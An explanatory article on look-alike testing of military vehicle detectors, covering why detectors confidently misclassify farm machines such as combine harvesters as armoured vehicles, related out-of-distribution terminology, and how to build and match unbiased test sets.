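# Look-Alike Tests for Military Vehicle Detectors: Farm Vehicles and Overconfident Misclassification

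## What is a look-alike test?

A look-alike test measures how an object detector, a program that finds and names objects in images, behaves on harmless objects that resemble the ones it learned to find. For a detector of military vehicles, the obvious look-alikes are tractors, combine harvesters and other large farm machines with boxy bodies, tracks or heavy wheels, and long parts that jut out. Suppose engineers train a detector on photographs of tanks and armoured carriers, then give it an unaltered photograph of an unmodified combine harvester in a wheat field. A person would recognise the harvester at a glance, but the detector draws a box around it and labels it "armoured vehicle" with a score of 0.9 out of 1. A reader cannot tell from the score that the label is wrong.

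### From image to score

Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, define an object detector as a model that takes an image and generates bounding boxes and classification scores for objects from a fixed list of classes. Several steps lie between the image and the boxes. A neural network first turns the pixels into features, numbers that encode edges, textures and shapes at each place in the image. From these it computes a large number of candidate boxes and, for each box, one raw number per class. Many detectors then convert the raw numbers z into scores with the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1:

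$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the class list has three entries, "armoured vehicle", "lorry" and "background", and the raw numbers for the box around the harvester are 4, 1 and 1, softmax gives about 0.91 for "armoured vehicle" and 0.045 for each of the others. The list has no entry for a harvester, so the right answer would have been "background", which means no box. Other designs score each class separately, and some also compute an objectness score for whether the box holds any object. A clean-up step usually removes boxes that overlap a higher-scoring box on the same object. The final output is a set of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

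Operators set an operating threshold, and the software reports only the detections that score above it. According to Montoya and colleagues, developers usually pick the threshold that gives the highest mean average precision on test images of the trained classes. Mean average precision summarizes how completely and how correctly the detector finds each class. Farm machines normally aren't considered in choosing the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the software reports the harvester as a military vehicle. A threshold of 0.95 would suppress that detection, along with every real tank that scored below 0.95.

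A detector shown an object of an unknown class either reports it as one of the trained classes or draws no box around it. Montoya and colleagues count both outcomes as dangers because they are concerned with uses such as automated driving, where overlooking an animal on the road matters as much as misnaming it. The second outcome is also common. In one of the existing test sets they examined, a widely used detector trained on driving scenes produced no box above its threshold in 59% of the images. For a military vehicle detector, however, drawing no box around a harvester is correct. A look-alike test therefore counts only false alarms, in which the detector reports a target where there is none.

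### New classes and new conditions

An input is in-distribution when it comes from the same classes and conditions as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when the training data did not cover its class or its conditions. The two kinds of OOD input call for opposite responses. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as separate axes: semantic shift, where the input belongs to a new category, such as a bicycle when the system has never learned bicycles, and covariate shift, where the categories stay the same but something else changes, such as when a system trained in daylight works at night.

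A harvester is a new class, whereas a known tank in snow is a known class in new conditions, and the detector should still report it as a tank. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), a study with 15 classes of military vehicle, includes a real example of new conditions. For seven of the classes, including the Leopard 2 and the T-90, the researchers collected web photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or multispectral camouflage. The vehicles are mostly still easy to see in these close-up pictures, so the main difficulty is telling one type from another when the covering hides the details that distinguish them. A detector that misses a netted Leopard 2 has failed to generalise, while one that reports a harvester as a Leopard 2 has generalised too far.

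New classes divide further by resemblance. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble a trained class, and far-OOD inputs do not. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, put the pieces together in a four-way split, which looks like this for a detector trained on summer photographs of tanks:

| Input | Term | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Another tank of a trained type, in summer | In-distribution | Report a tank |
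| The same type of tank in snow | Known class, new conditions | Report a tank |
| A combine harvester in a summer field | Near-OOD | No military report |
| A sailing boat | Far-OOD | No military report |

Papers use these terms less consistently than the table suggests. *COOkeD* (2025) treats the tank in snow as in-distribution, because a classifier ought to cope with it, and reserves OOD for new classes. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) uses OOD more broadly. For a network that learned traffic signs from pictures taken in Nevada, its examples include both a sign in the rain and a billboard with an elephant. Definitions of near and far also vary. In *COOkeD*, a near-OOD set differs from the training data only in its classes, while a far-OOD set also differs in visual conditions. Montoya and colleagues sort by how close the objects are in meaning and appearance, so a fox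 or a bear counts as near for a detector that learned dogs and cats. Their definition is the relevant one for farm machines, because they found that detectors localised close look-alikes more easily than remote objects and also mistook them for a trained class more often.

The *COOkeD* distinction is still useful in practice. If every tank in the training set stands in summer grass and every harvester in the test set stands in snow, a change in the detector's scores may come from the snow. Only a comparison under similar conditions isolates the effect of the new class.

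Confusion between two trained classes also differs from a look-alike error. In *Towards SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2024), a study of radar images, a network misclassified some T-72 tanks as D7 bulldozers, a class it had been trained on. In the harvester case, the detector cannot give the correct label because it has no harvester class.

### What "adversarial mimicry" means

"Adversarial mimicry" does not appear to be an established term, though it is a tempting name for the harvester error. No published study seems to use it for a test of detectors on farm vehicles, and both words already have other meanings.

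The concept of mimicry comes from biology. *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (2024) describes its classic form as a system of three parts: a model, a mimic that takes on the model's perceived characteristics, and a perceiver that the mimic fools. For example, some harmless moths deter bats by imitating the sounds of toxic moths. In a look-alike test, the armoured vehicle corresponds roughly to the model, the harvester to the mimic, and the detector to the perceiver. Unlike the moth, however, the harvester is shaped for cutting and threshing grain, and its driver gains nothing when the detector mistakes it for a military vehicle.

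In computer security, "mimicry" implies an attacker. *Attacking the First-Principle* (2026) presents a "mimicry attack" on software that recognises functions in compiled programs. The attacker alters a piece of code so that the classifier matches it to a chosen target. The study sorts results by whether the altered code still matches its original class and whether it now resembles the target, and it calls one of the four outcomes "mimicry". An older use appears in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of research on evasion attacks. There, mimicry is a term with an adjustable weight in the attacker's calculation. A larger weight makes the altered sample more closely resemble the class that the attacker wants the system to assign.

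"Adversarial" carries the same implication. IEEE's *Adversarial Machine Learning* describes a field that studies how adversarial inputs can deceive, manipulate or exploit models, and how to resist them. Its best-known subject is the computed perturbation. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) gives the standard form. The attacker starts from an original image x₀ and looks for a small change Δ that makes the model misread x₀ + Δ, while keeping the size of Δ below a limit ε. In the simplest method, the attacker computes which direction of change in each pixel would most increase the model's error, then shifts each pixel by ε in that direction. People cannot see the difference. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong class, and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

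In a look-alike test, Δ is zero. The detector receives the photograph as the camera took it, and the test requires no knowledge of the model's internal workings. RAND notes that in military conflict an adversary is unlikely to be able to inject noise directly into a remote sensor, which makes whole-image perturbations impractical there. Later researchers turned to patches, which are stickers with a colourful pattern that can fool a classifier. A look-alike test differs from these physical attacks because it uses an object such as an ordinary harvester, which is neither a patch nor a deliberate disguise meant to make one vehicle pass for another.

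A detector could pass every perturbation test and still fail on harvesters. An assurance of robustness to perturbations typically covers only pictures within distance ε of a known image, and a photograph of a harvester is much further than that from any photograph of a tank. Azeem and colleagues observe that such a proof may ensure correct behaviour under noise or rain, but not in front of an elephant. Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, list adversarial examples and objects of untrained classes as two separate risks with separate defences. They add that an adversary could also exploit the second risk, without perturbations or access to the training data. So although look-alike tests involve no intent to deceive, a detector in use could meet look-alikes that an adversary has chosen deliberately.

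The closest established term is "natural adversarial example". *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li et al., 2021) uses it for real-world examples that fool a model without any intentional modification. "Adversarial" here means only that the input is hard for the model. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (Lau, Kim et al., 2021) extends the idea to detectors. Lau and colleagues ran a detector over a large public image collection, kept the images on which it made an error with confidence above 0.8, and had people remove the mislabelled and ambiguous ones. The remaining errors included a shark detected as an airplane and a coin detected as a clock. These images were chosen because a detector had already failed on them. A farm-vehicle tester can instead choose harvesters for their resemblance to armoured vehicles before running any detector, which is necessary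 for the share of errors to count as a finding about harvesters.

Engineers who work on military target recognition use an older word, "confuser". Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, contrast confusers with "mission targets", the classes that a system should recognise. They distinguish in-library confusers, which appear in the training data without their real names so that the model learns to reject them, from out-of-library confusers, which first appear in the test. A harvester is an out-of-library confuser unless the training set includes harvesters. "Confuser" is a broader term than "look-alike" because a confuser need not be harmless. *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification* (2017) describes a network trained on three armoured vehicles, the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72, and then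 tested on two confusers, the ZIL-131 truck and the 2S1 self-propelled howitzer. A detector that calls a howitzer a tank gets the type of military vehicle wrong, whereas one that calls a harvester a tank reports a military vehicle where there is none.

### How often wrong, and how sure

A look-alike test measures how often a military vehicle detector reports a farm vehicle as a military one, and how high its confidence scores are when it does.

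The 2017 study expresses the first quantity as a probability of false alarm, which is the number of confusers the network classifies as targets divided by the number of confusers shown. With the study's 548 confuser images, 55 such errors would give a rate of about 10%. The rate depends on the threshold, so it means little unless the threshold is also reported.

The second quantity relates to calibration, the agreement between confidence scores and the share of detections that are correct. If a detector is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the detections it scores near 0.9 are correct. If only six in ten are correct, the detector is overconfident. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) list calibrated scores among the requirements for detectors in safety-critical settings such as automated driving. According to Flynn and colleagues, target recognition networks without calibrated scores are so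 overconfident on unseen targets that their outputs for mission targets and confusers look indistinguishable.

Testing whether a detector is overconfident requires real military vehicles as well as farm machines. If the test set holds only farm machines, every military report is an error whatever its score, so even a hundred harvesters reported as military vehicles would not establish overconfidence. A single harvester reported as a military vehicle with a score of 0.9 would not establish it either, since even a well-calibrated detector is wrong about one time in ten at that score.

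A detector can also make fewer errors than another but be more confident in them. Suppose two detectors are tested on the same 100 photographs of harvesters, with the threshold at 0.5. The first reports 30 of them as armoured vehicles, all with scores between 0.5 and 0.6. The second reports only 10, all with scores above 0.95. The second makes fewer errors at this threshold, but an operator who raises it to 0.7 removes all 30 of the first detector's false alarms and none of the second's.

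## Why does a detector score a farm vehicle as a military one?

A detector scores a combine harvester as an armoured vehicle mainly because the two share visible parts. The network learned in training to raise the score when it detects those parts. Unless the training images included harvesters, it had no examples from which to learn to lower the score for parts that only a harvester has. A closed list of classes, a familiar background or too few pixels on the vehicle can make the error worse, and engineers can test for each cause by changing one factor at a time.

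### How the score adds up

In a typical detector, the last layer computes the raw number for a class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of features. Each feature has an activation, which is high where the network finds a certain pattern in the image and close to zero where it doesn't. Each class has a weight for every feature, plus a constant called the bias. Detectors that score each class separately convert the logit z into a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

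$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

In a hypothetical detector, only four features affect the "armoured vehicle" score. Tracks add 2 to the logit, a boxy hull adds 1.5, a long protruding part adds 1 and drab paint adds 0.5. The bias is −3, so an object with only one of these features gets a low score. Suppose the detector is given a photograph of a dusty green harvester on rubber tracks. Its unloading auger, the tube that empties grain into a trailer, is swung out to the side. The harvester has all four features, so its logit is 2 and its score is 0.88.

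It also has a header, the wide cutting unit at the front, which no tank has. In this detector the header's weight is zero, so the part that would settle the matter for a person has no effect on the score. With a learned weight of −4 for the header, the logit would be −2 and the score 0.12. Smaller changes to the harvester have smaller effects:

| Change | Logit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.88 |
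| Repaint the harvester bright yellow | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Fold the auger out of sight | 1 | 0.73 |
| Hide the tracks behind the crop | 0 | 0.50 |
| Give the header a learned weight of −4 | −2 | 0.12 |

The header's weight is zero because of the way training adjusts weights. After each training image, the standard procedure subtracts from every weight a small multiple of

$$(p - y)\,a$$

where p is the score, y is 1 if the object is an armoured vehicle and 0 if it is not, and a is the activation of the feature. If no training image contains a header, a is always 0 and the weight never moves from its starting value, which is normally close to zero.

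Suppose the engineers now add a photograph of the harvester, labelled as background. The score p is 0.88 and y is 0, so the procedure lowers the weights for the header, tracks, hull, protrusion and paint, all of which the harvester activates. Photographs of tanks then push the last four weights back up, but none of them contains a header, so the header's weight keeps falling until harvesters score low. Hard-negative training uses this principle, with engineers adding look-alikes to the training images.

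### A list with no entry for harvesters

Detectors that use softmax can also give very different objects the same score, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The logits 4, 1 and 1 from the earlier softmax example give the same score as 1, −2 and −2. The first set could come from a clear view of a tank, and the second from an object that has little in common with an armoured vehicle but even less with the other classes. A higher threshold cannot separate two objects with the same score. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reports that a threshold on softmax scores improves the rejection of unknown objects somewhat but does not solve the problem.

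However, the forced choice seems to explain only a small part of the error. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, compared how well the highest logit and the highest softmax score separate trained classes from new ones. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image of a trained class scores higher than a randomly chosen image of a new one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The logit did only slightly better. On ten trained and ten new classes from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, its AUROC was 0.757, compared with 0.726 for the softmax score. On a similar collection with six trained classes, the figures were 0.883 and 0.878.

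Training on more classes made a much bigger difference. When Dietterich and Guyer retrained the CIFAR-100 network on its original ten classes plus 80 others, AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.886. None of the 80 were among the new classes in the test. The scores were computed using only the original ten classes, so the gain must have come from better features rather than from a better-fitting label for the new objects.

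An engineer can check how much the class list matters for harvesters by comparing their logits with those of tanks. If harvesters have clearly lower logits but similar scores, softmax is removing the difference. Retraining the detector with a harvester class is a broader test because it changes both the class list and the learned features. To separate the two effects, the engineer can follow Dietterich and Guyer by training with the extra class but leaving it out of the scoring.

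### Familiar parts count, unfamiliar ones barely do

The familiarity hypothesis is that a network gives a new object a low score because familiar features are missing, not because it detects anything new. Dietterich and Guyer tested it on a classifier trained on eight everyday classes, including boats and trains, with seven others held back, including buses and cars. To find the features that respond to an object rather than its surroundings, they blurred the object inside its outline and recorded which activations changed. Then, for 857 images of the held-back classes, they measured how much each type of feature lowered the top logit compared with an average image of the class the network had chosen.

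In the image with the lowest top logit, missing familiar features accounted for a drop of 6.2. Features that are normally inactive for the chosen class and lower its score, as a header with a negative weight would, accounted for another 1.1. Across all 857 images, familiar features produced nearly all of the variation in the top logit. In the highest-scoring images, the new objects activated these features even more strongly than an average image of the chosen class did. A tracked harvester with its auger out would probably score in this range. New objects score lower than trained ones on average, but a look-alike by definition has most of the familiar features, so its score may drop very little.

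The network may still contain information about the unfamiliar parts. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, argue that training gives each class many weights close to zero, so that the class can ignore features that only other classes need. They examined one class in Hiera-H, a large modern vision network. Forty images of the class had an average logit of 8.959, and the unknown objects that the network most confidently assigned to it averaged 8.143, so the two groups were hard to tell apart by logit alone. When they also compared each image's features, before and after weighting, with the averages for the class, the known images scored 0.647 and the unknown ones 0.369. The network had computed evidence that the objects were different, but the class's weights had suppressed most of it. These were the most confident errors for a single class, so the figures do not show how common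 such errors are.

*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) describes a harder case, in which the network has no feature for the new part. Methods that rely on familiar features then consistently miss the new object, and comparing the existing features more carefully won't help much. Which case applies to a harvester depends on what the detector was trained on. Many engineers start from a network trained on a large general collection of photographs, which usually includes farm machines. Such a network may well have a feature that responds to a header, even if the military classes don't use it, while a network trained only on military vehicles may have none.

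The studies disagree about whether unknown objects also produce weaker activations. In one of Dietterich and Guyer's networks, about ten features exceeded a fixed level on images of trained classes, compared with about six on images of new classes. Rabinowitz and colleagues point to networks in which unknown objects produced stronger activations, and argue that a strong enough activation can raise a logit even through a small weight. A tester therefore can't assume that a harvester will produce weaker activations than a tank.

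### Shape, texture and paint

A person would notice that a harvester's parts are in the wrong places for a tank, with the tube at the side and the cab high at the front. The convolutional networks of the 2010s, such as AlexNet and VGG-19, relied heavily on surface texture and short pieces of outline, and hardly at all on how the pieces fitted together. For such a network, flat panels, a tube and a row of track links can be enough to suggest a tank in almost any arrangement.

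Covering parts of an image one at a time can show which parts a classifier relies on. Henderson and Rothe (2017), in *Picasso*, tested VGG16, a close relative of VGG-19, on a photograph of Renault FT tanks. Their software moved a blank patch across the picture and recorded the probability of "tank" at each position. Covering parts of the sky did not change the classification, but the network became far less certain when the patch covered parts of the treads. Henderson and Rothe took this as a sign that the network used the right features, but the same reliance on treads would help produce a false alarm on a tracked harvester. The test used a single photograph and a general-purpose classifier, so it illustrates the method but is weak evidence of how much tank detectors depend on treads.

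For a harvester, the tester would cover the tracks, then the auger, then the header, and compare each effect with that of a same-sized patch on a plain side panel. This comparison is needed because the patch is itself an unfamiliar object and may lower the score wherever it is placed. If covering the tracks removes the false alarm and covering the header changes nothing, the detector behaves like the invented one above. Covering the header might also raise the score, which would mean the network had learned to treat the header as evidence against a tank.

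Paint needs a separate test because a patch hides colour and shape together. The tester can recolour the harvester from dusty green to bright yellow without changing the shadows and highlights, and do the same to a tank. If both scores fall by a similar amount, the detector uses colour as a general cue for military vehicles. If only the harvester's score falls, the tank's other features are probably enough to maintain its score without the green paint. A camouflage pattern changes texture as well as colour, so testing it requires a third version of each picture.

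Newer networks have improved on these results without removing the cause. Dietterich and Guyer cite a 2021 study by Vaze and colleagues, which found that a well-trained ordinary classifier matched specialised methods for detecting new classes. But new classes were still harder to detect when they resembled the trained ones. With a thousand trained classes and a thousand new ones, Dietterich and Guyer measured an AUROC of 0.818 for the less similar new classes and 0.732 for the more similar ones. The Hiera-H figures show that a much larger and more recent network can also give an unknown object nearly the same logit as a known one.

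### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) seems to offer a different, mathematical explanation. It studies networks built with ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

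Now take an image x and multiply all its pixel values by a growing factor α. Because the number of regions is finite, the scaled image eventually enters a last region and stays there. From then on each logit rises or falls along a straight line, and the gap between the steepest line and the others grows without limit. The softmax score of the steepest class k therefore approaches certainty:

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

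This holds for almost every x, as long as no two classes have the same slopes in the region. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to make a network less confident, doesn't prevent this, because the gaps between them still grow without limit.

Real images have a limited range of pixel values, so α cannot grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to such images. Networks can still be overconfident within the valid range, however. The researchers scaled up random noise until their networks were 99.9% confident, then forced the pixels back into that range. Normally trained networks still gave a score above 0.95 to at least 98.7% of the resulting pictures.

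Another experiment by Hein and colleagues suggests that a photograph of a harvester, which looks nothing like scaled-up noise, gets a high score for a different reason. They retrained their networks to score all classes equally on noise images, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the average top score on noise fell from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest possible with ten classes. The same network's average on CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs but other classes, stayed at 0.764. Similarly, the average for a network trained on handwritten digits fell from 0.654 to 0.239 on pictures of clothing, but only from 0.821 to 0.752 on a set that includes handwritten letters.

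If confidence on similar images came from the same extrapolation as confidence on noise, the retraining should have reduced both. Shared features explain the difference better. In the worked example, every activation is within the range that tanks produce, so the score of 0.88 requires no extrapolation.

### Backgrounds and the tank legend

A network can also learn to raise the score based on the vehicle's surroundings. If most tanks in the training images are in open country and most civilian vehicles are on roads, the network can learn to use open country as evidence for a tank. If the invented detector had an extra feature for fields with a weight of +1, it would give the harvester a score of 0.95.

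The best-known example of such a shortcut is almost certainly a legend. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. It seemed to work perfectly, but then someone noticed that all the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny ones, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on the website Gwern.net, collects many versions and finds no original report behind any of them. The versions also contradict each other. In a 1992 version by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI, the tanks were photographed in sunshine. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 2011 that the two rolls of film had been developed differently.

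Dreyfus did much to spread the story. He and Stuart Dreyfus called it a "legend" in a 1992 article, but his book of the same year tells it as fact in nearly the same words. *Detecting Tanks* compares the two and notes that the article gives no source either.

The story probably began with a question at a conference. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier on a network that could detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin suggested at the talk that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone had ever confirmed this. The essay connects his memory with a system for recognising tanks in aerial photographs, which Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall built at Philco-Ford and described in a 1964 paper. That connection is a conjecture, and the paper mentions no such failure. Kanal later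 recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. An earlier report from the project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images.

Documented shortcuts are usually less dramatic. The essay cites a 2011 study in which Torralba and Efros trained a classifier on cars from one photograph collection and tested it on cars from another. Its accuracy fell from 57% to 36%, a large drop but not a collapse. In a 2019 comparison by Lapuschkin and colleagues, an older type of classifier recognised horses by a copyright watermark. A convolutional network used the horse itself, though it may have relied on the sky to recognise aeroplanes. There was also a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow, another popular example, but its makers deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would notice.

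The essay concludes that shortcuts are real but that the legend exaggerates them. It points out that engineers now routinely vary the brightness and colour of training images, which makes it harder for a network to rely on the weather. That argument is convincing for brightness but less so for farmland, because a darkened picture still shows the tank in a field.

Swapping backgrounds shows how much the surroundings contribute to the score. A tester cuts out a harvester and a tank and pastes each into a wheat field, a military training ground and a car park. Differences between scenes for the same vehicle measure the effect of the background, and differences between vehicles in the same scene measure the effect of the vehicle. The comparison should use logits, because the sigmoid squeezes high scores together. A fall from 0.95 to 0.88 changes the logit by about one unit, as does a fall from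 0.73 to 0.50. Pasting can leave unnatural edges and lighting, so the tester also needs harvesters pasted from one wheat field into another as a control. The tester should also run the detector on the empty scenes, since a military detection there cannot come from a vehicle.

### When the image is too coarse

At half a metre per pixel, a tank hull seven metres long covers 14 pixels. A gun barrel and a harvester's auger are each about a pixel wide or less, and individual track links disappear. A harvester header nine metres wide spans 18 pixels, so a network that has learned to use it may still be able to tell the harvester from a tank. But farmers often detach the header to drive on a road, which removes the clearest remaining difference.

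In the worked example, even a well-trained detector can give the harvester a high score at low resolution. The header has a learned weight of −4, which at full activation takes 4 off the logit and gives a score of 0.12. If coarse pixels reduce the activation to a quarter, the header takes only 1 off the logit, and the score is 0.73.

To isolate the effect of low resolution, a tester shrinks sharp photographs of harvesters and tanks in steps and enlarges them back to their original size, so the vehicles lose only detail. If a harvester already gets a high military score in the sharp photograph, low resolution isn't the reason. The test needs tanks because lost detail affects their scores too. When Dietterich and Guyer strongly blurred objects from trained classes, the AUROC for telling them from sharp images of new classes fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to chance. Blurring had removed familiar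 features, so known objects looked unfamiliar. Coarse images may therefore cause missed tanks as well as false alarms. False alarms are probably more likely if the training images were equally coarse, because the network had to learn to recognise tanks from few features.

### Ambiguous images and missing training data

A detector can mislabel a farm vehicle because the image is too coarse or because its training images didn't include that kind of vehicle. Researchers call uncertainty in the image itself "aleatoric". For example, a blur of 14 pixels could be a farm vehicle or a military one, and a sharper image might resolve this, but more training photographs of the same quality would not. "Epistemic" uncertainty comes from gaps in what the network has learned. If a detector was trained without any harvesters, a sharper photograph of one would not help, but adding harvesters to the training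 images might.

Dietterich's lecture slides *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2021) distinguish four threats to a classifier. An input may have ambiguous features, resemble training examples with unreliable labels, lie where training data are scarce, or belong to a class absent from training. A clear photograph of a harvester belongs in the last group.

Training data can also lack certain sensors or viewing angles, rather than classes of object. Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* (2021) relays a Defense One report about an experimental US Air Force program. Major General Daniel Simpson said that engineers first gave the program data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right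 about 25% of the time and confident that it was right 90% of the time. The account is second-hand and doesn't explain how the confidence was measured. If it is accurate, the errors came from a new sensor and viewpoint, not a look-alike.

It is impossible to tell from the score alone which kind of uncertainty is present. A score of 0.5 may come from a blurred tank or from a clear view of a harvester with its tracks hidden, and a detector may give a score of 0.88 even if its training data contained no harvesters. Several networks trained separately on the same photographs may still agree about a harvester, because they may all have learned to rely on tracks and hulls. Dietterich and Guyer expect only modest gains from combining networks in this way unless the networks learn different features.

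*Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method on three datasets, none of which contained photographs. The method adds random noise to a trained network's weights and measures how much its outputs change. The size of the change separated known classes from unknown ones well when their features were distinct, but much less well when those features overlapped.

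## How is a look-alike test set built?

To build a look-alike test set, a tester defines what the detector should report and where it will work, picks farm machines that resemble its targets, and collects comparable photographs of both, along with control images. These choices can affect the result more than the model does. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) took a classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, a standard photograph collection, and ran it on 15 sets of photographs meant to show only unfamiliar objects. They used a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and the best of 21 out-of-distribution (OOD) scores for each set. The share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar ranged from 1.2% to 65.0% across the sets. On the hardest set, it ranged only from 64.4% to 80.2% across eight classifiers.

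### The detector's task and the candidate machines

The tester first writes a definition of each class the detector reports. An army lorry, for example, is not a target if the class is "armoured vehicle", but it is if the class is "military vehicle", and civilian lorries then become look-alikes.

The next step is to specify the conditions of use, including the camera, distances, viewing angles, seasons, terrain and operating threshold, because they affect which machines are worth testing. Seen from a drone overhead, a telehandler's lowered boom is a long bar that projects past the front of the vehicle, much like a gun barrel. A harvester's tracks are mostly hidden from overhead but clearly visible from a roadside camera.

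A first list of candidates might look like this:

| Machine | Shared with armoured vehicles | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Combine harvester | Boxy body, long auger, sometimes tracks | Header, high glass cab |
| Tracked tractor | Tracks, low heavy build | Large windows, no hull over the tracks |
| Self-propelled sprayer | Long folded booms, large wheels | High ground clearance, liquid tank |
| Telehandler | Boom that projects forward | Cab beside the boom, fork or bucket |
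| Grain trailer | Slab sides, several axles | No cab or engine, open top |

The false-alarm rate can depend heavily on which objects are on the list. *Evaluation of Drone Detection Technologies*, by Phung, Tan and colleagues, describes how three school students and a mentor from Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency tested the agency's own drone detector. They chose six types of "distractor" that resemble drones or often appear near them. At a threshold of 0.5, the model reported a drone in 88.0% of the helicopter images and 79.3% of the aeroplane images, but in 8% or fewer of the images of birds, cars, buildings and people. The overall rate was 31.0%, but it would have been about 4.7% without the helicopters and aeroplanes.

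An overall false alarm rate for "farm vehicles" would depend heavily on the mix of harvesters and trailers in the test set, so the tester should report a separate rate for each machine and measure how closely each one resembles the targets.

### Three measures of resemblance

The most direct way to measure similarity is to have people who know vehicles compare photographs of a farm machine with photographs of military vehicles and score how alike they look, say from 1 to 7. In a stricter version, the raters see each picture for a fraction of a second, or blurred to the resolution of the detector's camera, and the tester counts how often they mistake a farm machine for a military vehicle.

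Human ratings of similarity are easy to interpret, but they don't always predict what a network will confuse. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) introduced NINCO, a set of 5,879 photographs in 64 classes absent from ImageNet-1k. One of the best combinations of classifier and OOD score tested in the paper accepted 98% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals as familiar. The classifiers often confused these animals with sea lions, as many people would. The same combination also accepted 84% of the doughnuts, which networks confused with bagels, although human raters would probably have marked the doughnuts as an easy case.

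The second measure uses the features of an independent network, one that shares neither weights nor, ideally, training images with the detector. The tester crops each vehicle out of its picture, so that the background counts for less, and runs the crop through the network to get a list of features f. The resemblance of a harvester h to the military vehicles is its highest cosine similarity to any military vehicle t in a reference set:

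$$s(h) = \max_t \frac{f(h)\cdot f(t)}{\lVert f(h)\rVert\,\lVert f(t)\rVert}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the two lists of features point in the same direction. If harvesters average 0.8 similarity to the targets and hatchbacks 0.5, the network places harvesters closer to the targets. The values have no meaning outside that network, and two vehicles may score high because they both face left. Rozumnyi and colleagues combined feature similarity with human judgement. For each image, annotators compared the object with the trained classes that a vision-language model ranked closest and with classes that earlier annotators had often confused with the image's original label.

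The third measure is the error rate of an independent model. The tester trains a separate classifier on military vehicles, without any farm machines, and records how often it classifies each farm machine as military. This measure comes closest to what the test is meant to find out, but networks trained on similar pictures tend to make some of the same mistakes. A tester who chooses photographs by the separate classifier's errors is therefore partly choosing them by the tested detector's errors.

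A sensible compromise is to use human ratings to choose types of machine, then sample photographs of each type regardless of how any model scores them. The tester can record each photograph's feature similarity and check afterwards whether false alarms become more common as similarity rises.

### Why the tested detector must not choose the images

Suppose a tester has photographs of 1,000 different harvesters, and the detector reports a military vehicle in 50 of them, a rate of 5%. The tester keeps those 50 and adds 50 randomly chosen photographs from the rest. The false alarm rate on the new set is 50%, although the detector hasn't changed.

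Selecting photographs that another model gets wrong has a weaker version of the same effect. If a second network gets 100 of the photographs wrong, including 25 of the 50 that the detector gets wrong, the detector's error rate on a test set of those 100 is 25%.

Building the set from one detector's failures also biases comparisons between detectors. Suppose two detectors each fail on 50 of the 1,000 photographs but share only 10 failures. On a set made of the first detector's failures, the first fails on 100% of the photographs and the second on 20%, even though both have the same failure rate on the original 1,000.

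ImageNet-O, a widely used test set of unfamiliar objects, contains images that an older network, ResNet-50, confidently assigned to a trained class. ImageNet-A, a related set, was also selected using a network's errors. In a comparison by Rozumnyi and colleagues, a much stronger classifier accepted 18.0% of ImageNet-O as familiar, about the same as the 16.9% for NINCO, which was built by choosing classes rather than individual images that a network got wrong. Much of ImageNet-O's difficulty therefore seems to have been specific to the older network. About a fifth of ImageNet-O's images also show objects from the trained classes by mistake, which would tend to make the 18.0% too high.

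Collecting images that a detector misclassifies is still a good way to learn what confuses it, as long as the tester keeps those images out of the set used to estimate the error rate.

### Matching the photographs

Farm machines and military vehicles should appear at similar sizes, from similar angles, in the same seasons and against the same backgrounds. Size means the number of pixels across the vehicle, because a long lens can make a distant harvester look as large in the picture as a nearby one.

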